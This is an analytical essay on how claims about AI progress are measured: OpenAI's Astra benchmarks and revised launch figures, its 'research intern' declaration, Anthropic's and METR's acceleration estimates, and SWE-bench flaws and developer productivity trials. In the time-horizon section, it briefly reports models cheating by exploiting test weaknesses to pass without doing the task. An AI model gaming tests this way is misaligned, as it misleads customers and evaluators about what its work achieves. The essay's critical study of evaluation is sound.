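Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, combines results from many benchmarks into an Intelligence Index. In its first results for Astra, the model scored 61, the same as Sol and five points behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. OODA Loop's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra on Artificial Analysis benchmarks* reproduces the first summary, which described Astra as performing about as well as Sol on the index at a higher price.

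Six days after the launch, Artificial Analysis (2026) gave Astra a score of 53, tied with Fable 5.1 for first place and six points ahead of Sol. Astra had gained ground because Artificial Analysis had rebuilt its index with harder tasks and more private test sets, not because the model had improved. Artificial Analysis later changed the index again, and Astra scored 57 in version 5.0.1. Live Science's October review still said the score had stayed "completely flat", which was true only of the index version in use at launch.

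The results on individual tests are more informative than any of the totals. Astra did much better than Sol on long projects. In AA-Briefcase, which simulates several weeks of office work with thousands of files, it gained about 90 Elo points. Elo is a rating system from chess, and on its usual scale a lead of *d* points corresponds to an expected win rate of

1 / (1 + 10^(−*d*/400))

so 90 points means that Astra would beat Sol in about 63% of direct comparisons. Sol still made better-looking presentations. On GDPval-AA, a test of tasks from 44 occupations, Astra fell about 45 points behind Sol, which means that it would win only about 44% of the time. Artificial Analysis observed that Astra took 24 turns per task there, compared with Sol's 45, so it may have been stopping too early.

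TNW lists further losses on banking support, scientific programming and reasoning about long documents. Even where Astra did better, it often failed. On GDP.pdf, which tests reasoning about professional documents, it met every criterion on 31% of attempts, compared with 27% for Sol.

Artificial Analysis's results were close to some of OpenAI's own figures but not others. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of work on a computer's command line, OpenAI reported that Astra beat Sol by 57.9% to 37.3%, and Artificial Analysis got 59% to 40%. On the coding test DeepSWE, OpenAI reported Astra slightly ahead, at 74.1% to 72.7%, while Artificial Analysis found it behind, at 68% to 72%. On AutomationBench, OpenAI reported that Astra got more than twice Sol's score, but in Artificial Analysis's version of the test the lead was only 69% to 60%. Different harnesses or versions of the tests could explain these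 gaps, but a customer has no particular reason to expect OpenAI's setup rather than Artificial Analysis's.

| Claim or test | System | Conditions | Compared with | Tasks | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brockman's "AGI era" | Astra | None specified | Nobody in particular | Computer use, and work in general | Brockman, or each reader |
| ARC-AGI-3, Standard | Astra, maximum effort | Model keeps its own notes | Members of the public who finished | Unfamiliar games | ARC Prize |
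| ARC-AGI-3, Provider Adapter | Astra, high effort | Private reasoning kept, then summarized | The same people | The same games | ARC Prize |
| Intelligence Index | Astra, maximum effort | Artificial Analysis's own runs | Other models | Mixed benchmarks | Artificial Analysis |

None of these rows covers deployed performance. The closest evidence on OpenAI's launch page is praise from companies with early access, such as the legal software firm Harvey, which said Astra approached legal work "the way a discerning lawyer does". OpenAI chose which comments to print, and Harvey gave no count of failures. The table also has nothing like the broad list of achievements in Marcus's bet with Brundage.

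### The launch figures that changed

OpenAI published its launch page shortly after 2 p.m. on September 3, took it down, and put it back later that afternoon with different numbers. *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (Forlini, 2026) compared archived copies of the page. OpenAI first blamed the delay on a software bug, then on an internet outage, and finally said it could not disclose the reason but that it was unrelated to the benchmarks.

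| Figure | First version | Republished version | Later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Astra, internal hallucination test (lower is better) | 4.2% | 2% | 4.2% |
| Sol, the same test | 12.2% | 9.4% | 12.2% |
| Fable 5.1, FrontierMath Tier 4 | 87.8% | 78% | 83%, then 87.8% |
| Sol, FrontierMath Tier 4 | 83% | 80.5% | 83% |
| Sol, test on recent software flaws | 5.5% | 11.5% | 5.5% |
| Fable 5.1, HealthBench Professional | 56.6% | 58.1% | 58.1% |
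| Opus 5, HealthBench Professional | 54.5% | 56.4% | 56.4% |
| Astra, Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 57.7% | 57.9% | 57.9% |

OpenAI told Forlini that scores on most evaluations vary by a few percentage points from run to run, and that it had made fixes so the page showed its best estimate of available models' performance. Vincent Sunn Chen, who leads benchmark research at the data company Snorkel AI, was not surprised. He said the model version, harness and grading are usually all still changing in the last days before a launch. He wanted companies to say what had changed whenever they revised a figure.

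Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy were more suspicious and raised the possibility of "benchmaxxing", which means rerunning evaluations under different conditions to get the highest score. They also complained that Astra's technical document gave almost no details of the hallucination test, not even the number of questions.

That number matters because it determines whether the change could be noise. If a model makes an error on a proportion *p* of *n* independent questions, the standard error of the measured rate is

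√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*)

With *p* at 4.2%, the standard error is about 2 percentage points for a test of 100 questions, but less than half a point for one of 2,000. A fall from 4.2% to 2% could easily be chance on the smaller test, but probably not on the larger one. OpenAI's description suggests that its test measures false claims about the model's own capabilities, so the result doesn't contradict Artificial Analysis, which found a hallucination rate of 51% on its own test of factual knowledge, down from 92% for Sol.

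The table only weakly supports TNW's view that the revisions mostly favored Astra. The temporary changes to the mathematics scores made Astra's rivals look worse, but the change on software flaws and the lower hallucination rate that OpenAI briefly listed for Sol made Sol look better. The lasting revisions added 0.2 points to one of Astra's scores, 1.5 to Fable 5.1's health score and 1.9 to Opus 5's. The revisions look more like disorganization than a plan to deceive, although many people must have read the page while it showed the wrong numbers.

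A draft that OpenAI sent to journalists before the launch gave Astra 98.6% on ARC-AGI-3, and the public page gave 99.9%. These match ARC Prize's results for maximum and high effort, respectively, so OpenAI probably replaced one genuine result with a better one. According to a note on the page, its scores are "the maximum at any effort". Choosing the best score makes little difference on ARC-AGI-3, because all six Provider Adapter results are within about three points of each other. On a noisier test, a customer who has to pick one setting in advance should not expect to match the best of several runs.

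### When the tested model was not the released one

OpenAI acknowledged to Forlini that Sol's temporary 11.5% score on the test of software flaws came from a reasoning level that customers could not buy. AI companies had published scores for unavailable systems before, and on a larger scale.

In December 2024, OpenAI let ARC Prize test a preview of its o3 model on ARC-AGI-1, the first ARC-AGI benchmark. François Chollet, ARC Prize's other co-founder, announced the results in a statement that Willison (2024) quotes. The preview scored 75.7% within a computing budget of $10,000, and 87.5% with 172 times as much computing. Leading models had taken four years to get from 0% to 5%. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) said that people would need to update all their intuitions about what AI could do.

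OpenAI released a different version of o3 in April 2025, and at medium effort it solved only a little over half of the same set. ARC Prize still considered it the strongest publicly available model it had tested. At high effort, the models often returned no answer. The smaller o4-mini answered only 29 of 100 tasks and got 89% of those right, so a user who needed all 100 answers would have had about 26 correct ones. ARC Prize warned against reporting the 89% because the tasks the model answered were probably easier than the rest.

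Meta's Llama 4 case, also from April 2025, involved LMArena, a public leaderboard where people vote for the better of two anonymous answers. Meta submitted an experimental version tuned for conversation, which ranked near the top, but the version that developers could download ranked far lower when LMArena tested it. Forlini reports that Meta denied artificially boosting its scores, while an article carried by BusinessGhana says the company admitted promoting the scores of a version that differed from the one it released. Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, later said the company had "fudged" the results.

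Astra's case is milder because ARC Prize disclosed both harnesses and developers can turn on the settings behind the 99.9% score. TNW argues that OpenAI earned the score with an assembled system but sells a model. That description is fair for the API, OpenAI's service for connecting its models to other software, but less fair for ChatGPT and Codex, where OpenAI supplies the memory features itself.

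The product was already diverging from the system ARC Prize tested. At launch, OpenAI introduced an experimental way for Astra to manage its memory in Codex, using lasting notes and a searchable history instead of repeated summaries, and planned to make it the default within weeks. The new method may well be better than summarizing, but neither of ARC Prize's scores reflects it.

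## OpenAI's "automated research intern": a dated goal declared met

Three days after launching GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI declared that it had built an "automated research intern", a goal it had set almost a year earlier. Unlike Brockman's "AGI era", this goal had a deadline, so OpenAI could have publicly missed it. But OpenAI itself defined what counted as an intern, collected the data and judged whether it had met the goal.

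### Whether the target moved

Sam Altman announced the goal in a livestream in October 2025. When someone asked him when AGI would arrive, he said the term had become "hugely overloaded" and named a different target, "a true automated AI researcher" by March 2028, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI roadmap revealed*. The intern was due first, by September 2026. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, said the intern would significantly accelerate human research, while the 2028 system would run research projects independently, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI targets full scale autonomous AI researcher by early 2028*.

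The task length came later, in March 2026, when *OpenAI is throwing everything into building a fully automated researcher* (Heaven, 2026) described an "autonomous AI research intern" that could handle tasks that would take a person a few days. OpenAI's declaration of September 6, *Research acceleration* (2026), kept that task length. By its definition, an intern can do "well-defined research tasks under human direction", including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

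OpenAI therefore didn't shorten the tasks after seeing its results. "Well-defined" and "under human direction" make the goal easier than "autonomous" suggests, though they fit the word "intern", since interns usually work under supervision. The larger problem is that no version of the goal, including the first, gives a success rate or limits how much a person may help. The word "including" also makes the goal easier to meet, because a system that spent nearly all its time on one-hour tasks would qualify if it sometimes finished a three-day one.

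### How OpenAI measured success

OpenAI used an AI system, which it calls an agentic classifier, to judge whether coding agents had succeeded at the tasks researchers gave them. It grouped the tasks by how long a person would probably need to do them. These data have an advantage over most benchmark scores because they show how the agents performed when deployed to OpenAI's own researchers.

From January to July, success rates generally rose in several of the groups. But OpenAI reports that agents still needed significant steering. Over half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour group involved at least one human intervention. Eight hours is one working day. Tasks of two or three days matter most under the definition, but the text of the declaration gives no success rate for them.

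The classifier could not always tell how a task had ended, and OpenAI left those cases out. Suppose 60 out of 100 tasks clearly succeed, 10 clearly fail and 30 are uncertain. The reported success rate would be 60 ÷ 70, or about 86%, but the real rate could be anywhere from 60% to 90%. OpenAI doesn't say in its text how many cases it excluded.

Most of the other figures in the declaration measure activity. By mid-August, OpenAI's research organization was using 3.1 eight-hour days of agent time for every day of human labor. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that this ratio shows how much work OpenAI hands to agents, not how many researchers they could replace. An agent that makes no progress for eight hours adds as much to the total as one that solves the problem in that time. Researchers also ran a record number of experiments each, but they had more computing power.

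The fall in requests for help is better evidence. Researchers posted fewer questions in one of the main internal support channels, and one team stopped holding office hours for troubleshooting. Agents seem to have replaced some of that human help. But high-level planning remained a minimal part of the agents' output, and people still chose which ideas to pursue.

### Two readings of one chart

The futurist Ramez Naam was much less impressed by the same data. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, he writes that OpenAI's agents succeeded without human intervention on only 86% of tasks that would take a person less than 15 minutes. He estimates that they reached 80% reliability on tasks of roughly 15 minutes, and that July was similar to the average for the first seven months of the year. By his extrapolation from benchmarks, GPT-5.6 Sol should have managed tasks about 16 times as long,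 though he concedes that benchmark tasks differ from those in OpenAI's data.

OpenAI and Naam can both be right because they count different successes. Suppose agents attempt 100 tasks of four to eight hours and 80 succeed, 45 of them after a person has stepped in. The success rate is 80% if human direction is allowed and 35% if only unaided successes count. OpenAI's real figures may be quite different, but if more than half of the successes needed help, the unaided rate must be below 50% even if every task eventually succeeded.

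OpenAI's figure also counts minor and major interventions alike. A researcher who tells an agent to use a different dataset and then gets a finished analysis has saved most of a day, while one who finds the bug and explains how to fix it has done much of the work. Human interns ask for help too, and OpenAI published no comparison with them, so a high rate of intervention doesn't show that the system falls short of an intern.

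The data are good evidence that agents can do useful research tasks with supervision, but they don't support leaving agents to work alone for a day. Naam cares about unsupervised work because an AI that improved itself without people would have to complete many tasks in sequence over weeks or months. His flat trend is less certain than it looks because researchers choose what to delegate. If they give better agents harder or vaguer tasks, the success rate can stay level while the agents improve.

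### What it means for Claude to "lead"

Anthropic published its own measure, the R&D Automation Index, on September 17. The index uses a scale from Epoch AI that runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where it works without people. At AL3, AI "collaborates" by doing large chunks of work under close direction. At AL4, it "leads", meaning it can complete most of a task from a high-level prompt under human supervision, according to Raj in *AI is now building AI*.

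Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, but none was at AL5, where an AI would have to identify a problem, then develop, test and deploy a solution by itself. A person therefore remains in charge even of the work Claude leads. OpenAI's intern would probably fall between AL3 and AL4.

Anthropic built the index from internal records, including Slack messages, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*. It used its own models to rate how much Claude had done. Anthropic acknowledged the risk of using AI to evaluate AI's work and the lack of a standard method, according to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*.

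Both companies' figures soon appeared in a paper by Pachocki, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton and others. According to the summary in InfoCom's *Ερευνητές ζητούν κρατικό έλεγχο πριν από μια πιθανή «έκρηξη νοημοσύνης»* (2026), OpenAI's systems "systematically" completed tasks that would take its staff days. OpenAI had claimed only that its system *can* do such tasks. The authors signed in a personal capacity, but Pachocki had helped to set the goal, so the paper does not independently confirm that OpenAI met it.

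The growth in AI-led work also didn't translate directly into faster progress. In September, Anthropic found no sustained doubling of its pace of development. Its estimate in the technical document for Claude Opus 5.5 was a speedup of at least 1.5 times, according to thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. OpenAI's declaration suggests why progress might lag behind automation: the tasks that are hardest to automate become the bottleneck. If a fraction *f* of the work becomes *k* times as fast and the rest stays the same, the whole becomes faster by a factor of

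1 / ((1 − *f*) + *f*/*k*)

If the 26% of the work that Claude leads had taken 26% of everyone's time and now took none, the work as a whole would go only 1.35 times as fast. A larger speedup would have to come partly from the work on which Claude only collaborates.

### Giving agents an unpublished research question

The most direct outside test came before OpenAI's declaration. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the central questions of two papers that their authors had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but not yet made public, so the agents could not look up the answers. One question concerned the personas that language models adopt. The other asked for a way to detect when a model that works on tables of data is given data unlike what it has seen before. The papers' authors graded the agents' results as they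 would conference submissions.

Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model, and separate credits for running experiments. The agents did all the engineering. They searched the literature, repaired faulty computing environments, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete papers. The staff patched a bug in the harness, extended the deadline by a day and asked for more readable drafts. Nine of the 11 project collaborators who gave predictions had expected the agents to do worse and get stuck in a loop of errors.

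The original authors nevertheless rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. They found the choice of data and experiments poorly justified, the writing hard to follow and the conclusions unsupported. In the second paper, the agent tried a few signals from inside the model, found that none worked and concluded that no such signal would. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed it, called that conclusion "a huge leap".

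The logs show how the agents went wrong. The one studying personas planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. Neither agent spent half of its $3,000 budget. Both sent their drafts to AI reviewers, which raised many of the objections that the human experts made later. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats instead of redesigning the research, and they gave too much weight to the most lenient AI reviewer. Both papers also exceeded the conference's page limit.

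Another run on one of the questions, with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own Codex harness, reproduced nearly all of these failures. But two papers are a very small sample, and the graders knew that AI had written them. The graders had also already answered the questions in their own way. Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, also on the team, had publicly doubted the importance of AGI declarations, although they released reviews and logs so that others could check their work.

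Kirgis and colleagues don't refute OpenAI's claim, because their questions were open-ended and had taken the original researchers months, while OpenAI's intern only has to do well-defined tasks. The agents' engineering work is some evidence that it could do those. The rejections are better evidence of how far models of mid-2026 were from the independent researcher that OpenAI has promised for 2028. Astra might do better, but nobody appears to have published the same test with it.

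### METR's investigation of Anthropic

No outsider appears to have checked OpenAI's declaration since September either. The closest equivalent is METR's assessment of Anthropic, which gave METR about 11 weeks of access to staff, internal data and results from unreleased models. METR published its findings on November 5, estimating that Anthropic was improving its models roughly twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025 (plausible range 1.3 to 3 times), according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

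That is higher than Anthropic's own estimate in September, partly because of newer models. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* puts the speedup on Anthropic's index of benchmarks at 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). The technical document for Haiku 5.5, a smaller model, had put it at 1.7 times, excluding the latest unreleased models.

METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI, though it was very unsure of that share. If Anthropic's pace has doubled, this share implies that without AI it would be about 1.2 times what it was before. Most of the help came from AI working as an assistant rather than from fully autonomous contributions. This fits both OpenAI's account and Naam's, because researchers can work faster with agents that still need supervision.

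In informal polls, employees reported being around 12 times as productive with Anthropic's best internal model, but METR considered this very weak evidence. Even if the employees were right, a twelvefold gain on 55% of the work would only double the overall pace by the formula above. METR (2026) had already criticized Anthropic in May for relying on a staff survey with a small sample and poor framing.

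Chan and Huamani explain in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that the report's benchmarks cover well-specified tasks, so METR may have overstated the improvement on messier work. Anthropic also removed most of the evidence METR considered most useful. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that this made METR's work harder to check. In a statement carried by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he said the details were commercially sensitive and could help other developers go faster.

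| Claim or test | System | Conditions | Compared with | Tasks | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's intern | OpenAI's coding agents | Ordinary use, with human help | Estimated human time | Tasks from OpenAI's researchers | OpenAI, using an AI classifier |
| Anthropic's index | Claude | Ordinary use, with human help | Nobody | Anthropic's AI research and development | Anthropic's own models |
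| Kirgis and colleagues | Claude Opus 4.8 | Six days, $3,000 for the model | Standard of a leading conference | Two open research questions | The original authors |
| METR's report | Anthropic's models, some unreleased | Internal data, partly redacted | Anthropic's earlier pace | Well-specified benchmark tasks | METR |

### What would verify the claim

To verify OpenAI's claim, outsiders would need results from every attempt at tasks that take a skilled researcher a few days, including the abandoned and uncertain attempts. Outsiders would also need to know how many minutes of human help each task took, since an agent that finishes a three-day task after two days of coaching saves little time. Experts could then grade a sample of the work without seeing the classifier's verdicts, which would show how often the classifier is wrong.

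Comparing agents with junior researchers would be more informative. OpenAI could draw up a list of well-defined tasks, assign each at random to an agent or a junior researcher, and allow both the same amount of a supervisor's time. Graders could then judge the results without knowing who or what had produced them. This would directly test whether the agents work at the level of an intern, and fixing the list beforehand would stop anyone from picking the tasks that agents happen to do well.

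Companies currently decide what to reveal about automated AI research. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, says the evidence depends almost entirely on "patchy, voluntary releases". The paper by Hinton and his co-authors proposes auditors inside the companies and mandatory reports on how much research AI does. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that Anthropic plans to give several outside organizations access comparable to that of its employees.

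If an auditor were only given access, the public would still have to rely on the auditor's judgement, as it does with METR's redacted report. But McCandlish's reason for secrecy applies much more to research methods than to counts of attempts, successes and minutes of help. An auditor could publish those counts without explaining how any model works. OpenAI could also publish the pass mark for its automated researcher now, before March 2028, when it will have its own results to judge.

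## Software engineering: from benchmark scores to working code

When Kirgis and colleagues gave AI agents open research questions, the agents did all the engineering, but experts rejected the resulting papers. Outsiders have also compared AI with people most often on coding, partly because open-source projects publish every change to their code. Gordon Worley compared the models he was using in early 2026 with a junior engineer. AI companies usually supported such comparisons with a model's score on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software problems.

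### How SWE-bench scores a model

SWE-bench, released in 2023, takes its problems from 12 open-source Python projects. In these projects, people describe bugs or missing features in "issues". To address an issue, a developer writes a change to the code, called a patch, and submits it as a pull request. The project's maintainers review it and decide whether to merge it into the official code.

The model gets the text of an issue that people have already resolved and the code from before the fix. It writes a patch, and the benchmark runs two sets of tests that the model cannot see. Tests in the first set fail on the old code and should pass if the patch resolves the issue. Tests in the second set pass on the old code and should still pass unless the patch has broken something else. The model gets credit only if its patch passes every test.

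OpenAI created SWE-bench Verified in 2024. Three engineers reviewed each of 1,699 problems from the original SWE-bench, and OpenAI kept 500. By February 2026, the best score was 80.9%. The benchmark doesn't cover deciding what to build or responding to reviewers, so this score doesn't show that AI could do four-fifths of an engineer's work. It also has no real human baseline. The original developers' patches score 100%, but the tests came from the same pull requests as those patches.

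### Which flaws raise the score and which lower it

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that its o3 model did not consistently solve in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem. They found serious flaws in the tests or description for at least 59.4% of the problems (about 82).

OpenAI had recommended switching to a harder benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, but withdrew the recommendation later in 2026 after auditing the benchmark's 731 public tasks. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that an automated process judged 200 of the tasks broken (27.4%) and human engineers judged 249 broken (34.1%). OpenAI estimated that about 30% were broken overall.

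The flaws bias scores in different directions.

| Flaw | What happens | Effect on score |
|---|---|---|
| Tests too strict | A correct patch fails because it uses a different function name | Lowers it |
| Tests too broad | The issue describes one bug, but the tests check fixes for three | Lowers it |
| Instructions incomplete or misleading | The model builds something other than what the tests require | Lowers it |
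| Tests too weak | An incomplete fix passes | Raises it |
| Contamination | The model saw the problem or its solution in training | Raises it |

Contamination can also help a model pass an unfair test. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required a parameter called "edit_only" that wasn't in the issue. The model's reasoning included the fact that a later version of the software introduced this parameter. A better programmer who had never seen that version would probably have failed the tests.

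If nobody could fairly solve the 82 flawed problems, a perfect programmer would score about 84% on the whole benchmark, three points above the best model of early 2026. That ceiling is uncertain, because Epoch AI estimated that 5% to 10% of the problems are flawed, which would raise it to at least 90%. OpenAI also chose problems that o3 tended to fail, so its audit was likely to find tests that were too strict and miss those that were too weak.

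The scores on SWE-bench Pro are more clearly suspicious. The best pass rate rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If 30% of the tasks are broken, a model that solved only the sound ones would score at most 70%, so the best model must have passed at least a third of the broken tasks. Weak tests could account for much of this, since for 9.4% of all tasks they were the engineers' most common choice of main fault. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark because models were copying solutions from the projects' histories.

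### Would maintainers merge the patches?

METR (2026) asked four maintainers from three SWE-bench Verified projects to review 296 patches by five AI models. Almost all of these patches had passed the automated tests. The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written patches that the projects had merged. METR didn't tell them which patches were human-written.

The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human patches, although all of them had been good enough for the real project. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by that figure, so a model whose patches were accepted for 34% of the problems would get an adjusted score of 34 ÷ 68, or 50%. Even after this adjustment, the models' scores averaged about 24 percentage points below their automated scores. METR concludes that maintainers would not merge roughly half of the patches that pass the tests.

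Some of the rejected patches didn't resolve the issue or had bugs, and others broke code elsewhere in the project. These cases are the most worrying because the tests missed faults that a user might encounter. Maintainers rejected many other patches for poor code quality, for example because the code was too long or ignored the project's standards. Such patches may work but make later changes harder. Claude 4 Opus failed fewer tests than its predecessor, but complaints about quality offset much of that gain. Claude 4.5 Sonnet improved mostly in code quality, where GPT-5 was considerably worse than Anthropic's models.

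METR doesn't claim that the models were incapable of writing acceptable patches. The models had one attempt and no feedback, whereas a human developer can usually revise a pull request after a review. However, the maintainers ignored the AI patches' lack of new tests, which a real project might have required. The newest model in the study dates from September 2025, so current models may do better.

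Maintainers of live projects often know or suspect that AI wrote a pull request, and this can affect their decision. *An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests* (2026) examines pull requests that maintainers marked as low-quality AI work. Some contained an incorrect fix or could not be built into a working program. But some maintainers refused to review AI code on principle, or gave no reason except that it looked AI-generated. Maintainers closed most of the pull requests without comment. A rejection rate from live projects measures attitudes to AI as well as the quality of its code, so METR's blind review is a better test of quality.

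### What a time horizon measures

A single benchmark score hides the difference between short and long tasks. METR's time horizon, which METR (2026) updated in January with more tasks, is an attempt to show it. METR estimates how long each task takes a skilled person, then fits a curve to the model's results. If *t* is the human time, the chance of success is roughly

1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*b*)

where *h* is the 50% time horizon and *b* describes how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the chance is one half. The 80% horizon is the task length at which the same curve gives a chance of 80%, which works out as

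*h* / 4^(1/*b*)

In February 2026, METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.6 could complete tasks that take a person about 14.5 hours with a 50% success rate, but only tasks that take just over one hour with an 80% success rate. Extending that curve to 95% gives about three minutes. That extrapolation is too rough to rely on, but it shows why an employer who needs dependable work should not plan around the 50% figure. Because these times measure how long a person would take, they don't show how long the model can run unattended.

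The horizon also depends on how success is judged. On the SWE-bench problems, METR estimated a 50% horizon for Claude 4.5 Sonnet of about 50 minutes when automated tests decided success, but only 8 minutes when maintainers did. METR is confident that the automated figure is much too high. It is less confident in the exact figures because most of the problems are of similar length.

Cheating can have an even larger effect. A model cheats when it exploits a weakness in the test to pass without doing the task. METR's June 2026 time-horizon estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure and over 270 hours if it counted as success. With cheating on long tasks counted as success, the model's success rate barely falls across the range of task lengths METR has, so the length at which it would reach 50% is pure extrapolation. METR doesn't consider either figure robust.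 The lower one is more relevant to a customer, who gains nothing from a program that only appears to work.

### A randomized trial with experienced developers

Most people who use AI to write code work alongside it, so METR also tested whether AI made them faster. Its 2025 trial recruited 16 experienced developers from major open-source projects, where they had worked for five years on average. The developers chose 246 tasks from their own to-do lists, most of which they could complete in an hour or two, and estimated how long each would take with and without AI. METR then randomly assigned each task to allow or forbid AI. When AI was allowed, the developers mostly used Cursor Pro, a code editor with built-in AI, and the Claude models of the time.

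Without random assignment, developers might have saved AI for easy tasks, which would have made it look more helpful than it was. Each developer also worked under both conditions, so differences in skill between developers could not explain the result.

Tasks took 19% longer with AI (95% confidence interval 2% to 39%). The developers had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and outside experts had expected an even larger cut. Afterward, the developers still believed AI had cut their time by 20%.

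These developers knew their projects extremely well, so AI had less to offer them than it might offer a newcomer. According to METR (2025), the finding that people are bad at estimating how much AI speeds them up is much more robust than the finding that AI slows developers down. Automated benchmark scores had also been misleading. The best models at the time could complete 40% to 52% of SWE-bench Verified's problems on their own, which made a slowdown among people using them seem unlikely.

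METR began a larger trial in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. According to METR (2026), tasks took 18% less time with AI for the original group (interval from 38% less to 9% more) and 4% less for the new group (15% less to 9% more). Both intervals include zero, so the results alone do not establish a speedup.

The trial probably underestimated the benefit, because some developers withheld tasks they no longer wanted to do without AI. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had done this. One avoided submitting work that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 by hand. If all of a developer's tasks took equally long without AI, and AI halved the time for half of them and made no difference to the rest, the true saving would be 25%. But the trial would find no saving if the developer withheld every task that AI would help with.

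METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which may have discouraged participation. Some developers did other work while an agent was running, so their recorded times were unreliable. METR believes that AI was speeding developers up by early 2026, and calls the acceleration "material" in a progress report (METR, 2026). That is plausible, but the conclusion is based partly on interviews and on reasoning about who was missing from the data.

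People's own estimates have kept rising. In a survey by METR (2026), respondents said AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025 and twice as valuable in March 2026. The original trial was finding a slowdown in March 2025, though it measured speed rather than value and studied a different group. METR suspects that the larger estimates are too high. Its own staff, who knew about the earlier mistake, gave the lowest answers of any group it examined.

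### A company that doubled its pull requests

In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double their merged pull requests within a year. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 of the company's developers from January 2024 to April 2026. The average active developer wrote 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many.

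AI may not have caused the whole increase. He and colleagues estimated that AI had raised output by 46% when they compared each developer's output with that developer's earlier output and with coworkers' output in the same month. Two stricter methods gave increases of only about 14% and 18%, neither statistically significant at the usual 5% level. He and colleagues argue that these methods underestimate an effect that grows as people gain experience. The company also gave its developers unlimited access to AI tools, so it was an unusually favorable place to look for a gain.

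A target based on pull requests gives people a reason to split their work into smaller pieces. There is little sign of this, since the median pull request grew from 35 to 61 changed lines, and the number of new features per developer also rose. Bug fixes rose even faster, but He and colleagues could not tell how many repaired mistakes in AI-written code.

The share of pull requests that developers merged fell from 91% to 85%, and they did not revert a larger share of changes afterward. But the share that got any human review fell from 89% to 68%, while the share that got an automated AI review rose from about 19% to 84%. For the average developer, this means the number of pull requests that no person had reviewed rose from about two a month to 14. The fairly steady merge rate is therefore weak evidence of quality. The steady revert rate is better evidence, though it misses unnoticed faults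 and code that will be hard to maintain.

The gain also depended on the age of the code. Adopting AI raised output by 44% in projects the company had started since 2022, but by only 12% in older ones, and the 12% could be due to chance. This fits METR's first trial, in which developers worked on mature projects.

### Where the gain shrinks

More pull requests don't necessarily mean more software for users. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, where many projects keep their code. They compared each developer who adopted AI with a similarly active developer from the same week a year earlier. The table shows the combined effect of autocomplete, agents that work alongside a developer and agents that work alone.

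| Stage | Output after adopting AI, as a multiple |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

Commits rose by 180%, but releases rose by only 30%. Part of the drop in gains at the early stages may be because AI writes longer code. Longer code doesn't explain the drop between pull requests and releases as easily, which Demirer and colleagues attribute to work that people still do, such as reviewing changes and preparing releases.

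They describe each stage as combining the output of the previous stage with human effort, and estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25, which means that one is a poor replacement for the other. As an illustration, suppose the two start out equally important and the amount of human effort stays the same. If AI multiplies the incoming work by *k*, the stage's output is multiplied by

((*k*⁻³ + 1) / 2)^(−1/3)

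When *k* is 2.8, output rises by 24%. Even an unlimited supply of code would raise it by only 26%, because people would still have to do the rest of the work. The real weights may differ, but the limit arises whenever human effort is fixed and hard to replace.

Almost none of the gain shows up in how much people use new apps. Demirer and colleagues examined the Apple and Google app stores, the Chrome Web Store and SourceForge. The number of new apps rose in most of them, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise in any. The extra apps may be poor, or people may not have found them yet. Quartz (2026) notes that the study leaves out companies' internal software and that code written now may ship months later, so some of the gain could still appear.

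Internal company data also show a bottleneck in review. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) studied 718 firms and found that coding gains from AI did not fully carry through to software output. When firms used agents, more changes needed revision. According to TechRadar's *AI agents are great at writing new code*, code output rose by 30%, but completed software did not increase by a statistically significant amount, and average review time rose from 7.03 to 10.48 days. The company that He and colleagues studied had relieved the same pressure by automating much of its review.

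| Claim or test | System | Conditions | Compared with | Tasks | Judge |
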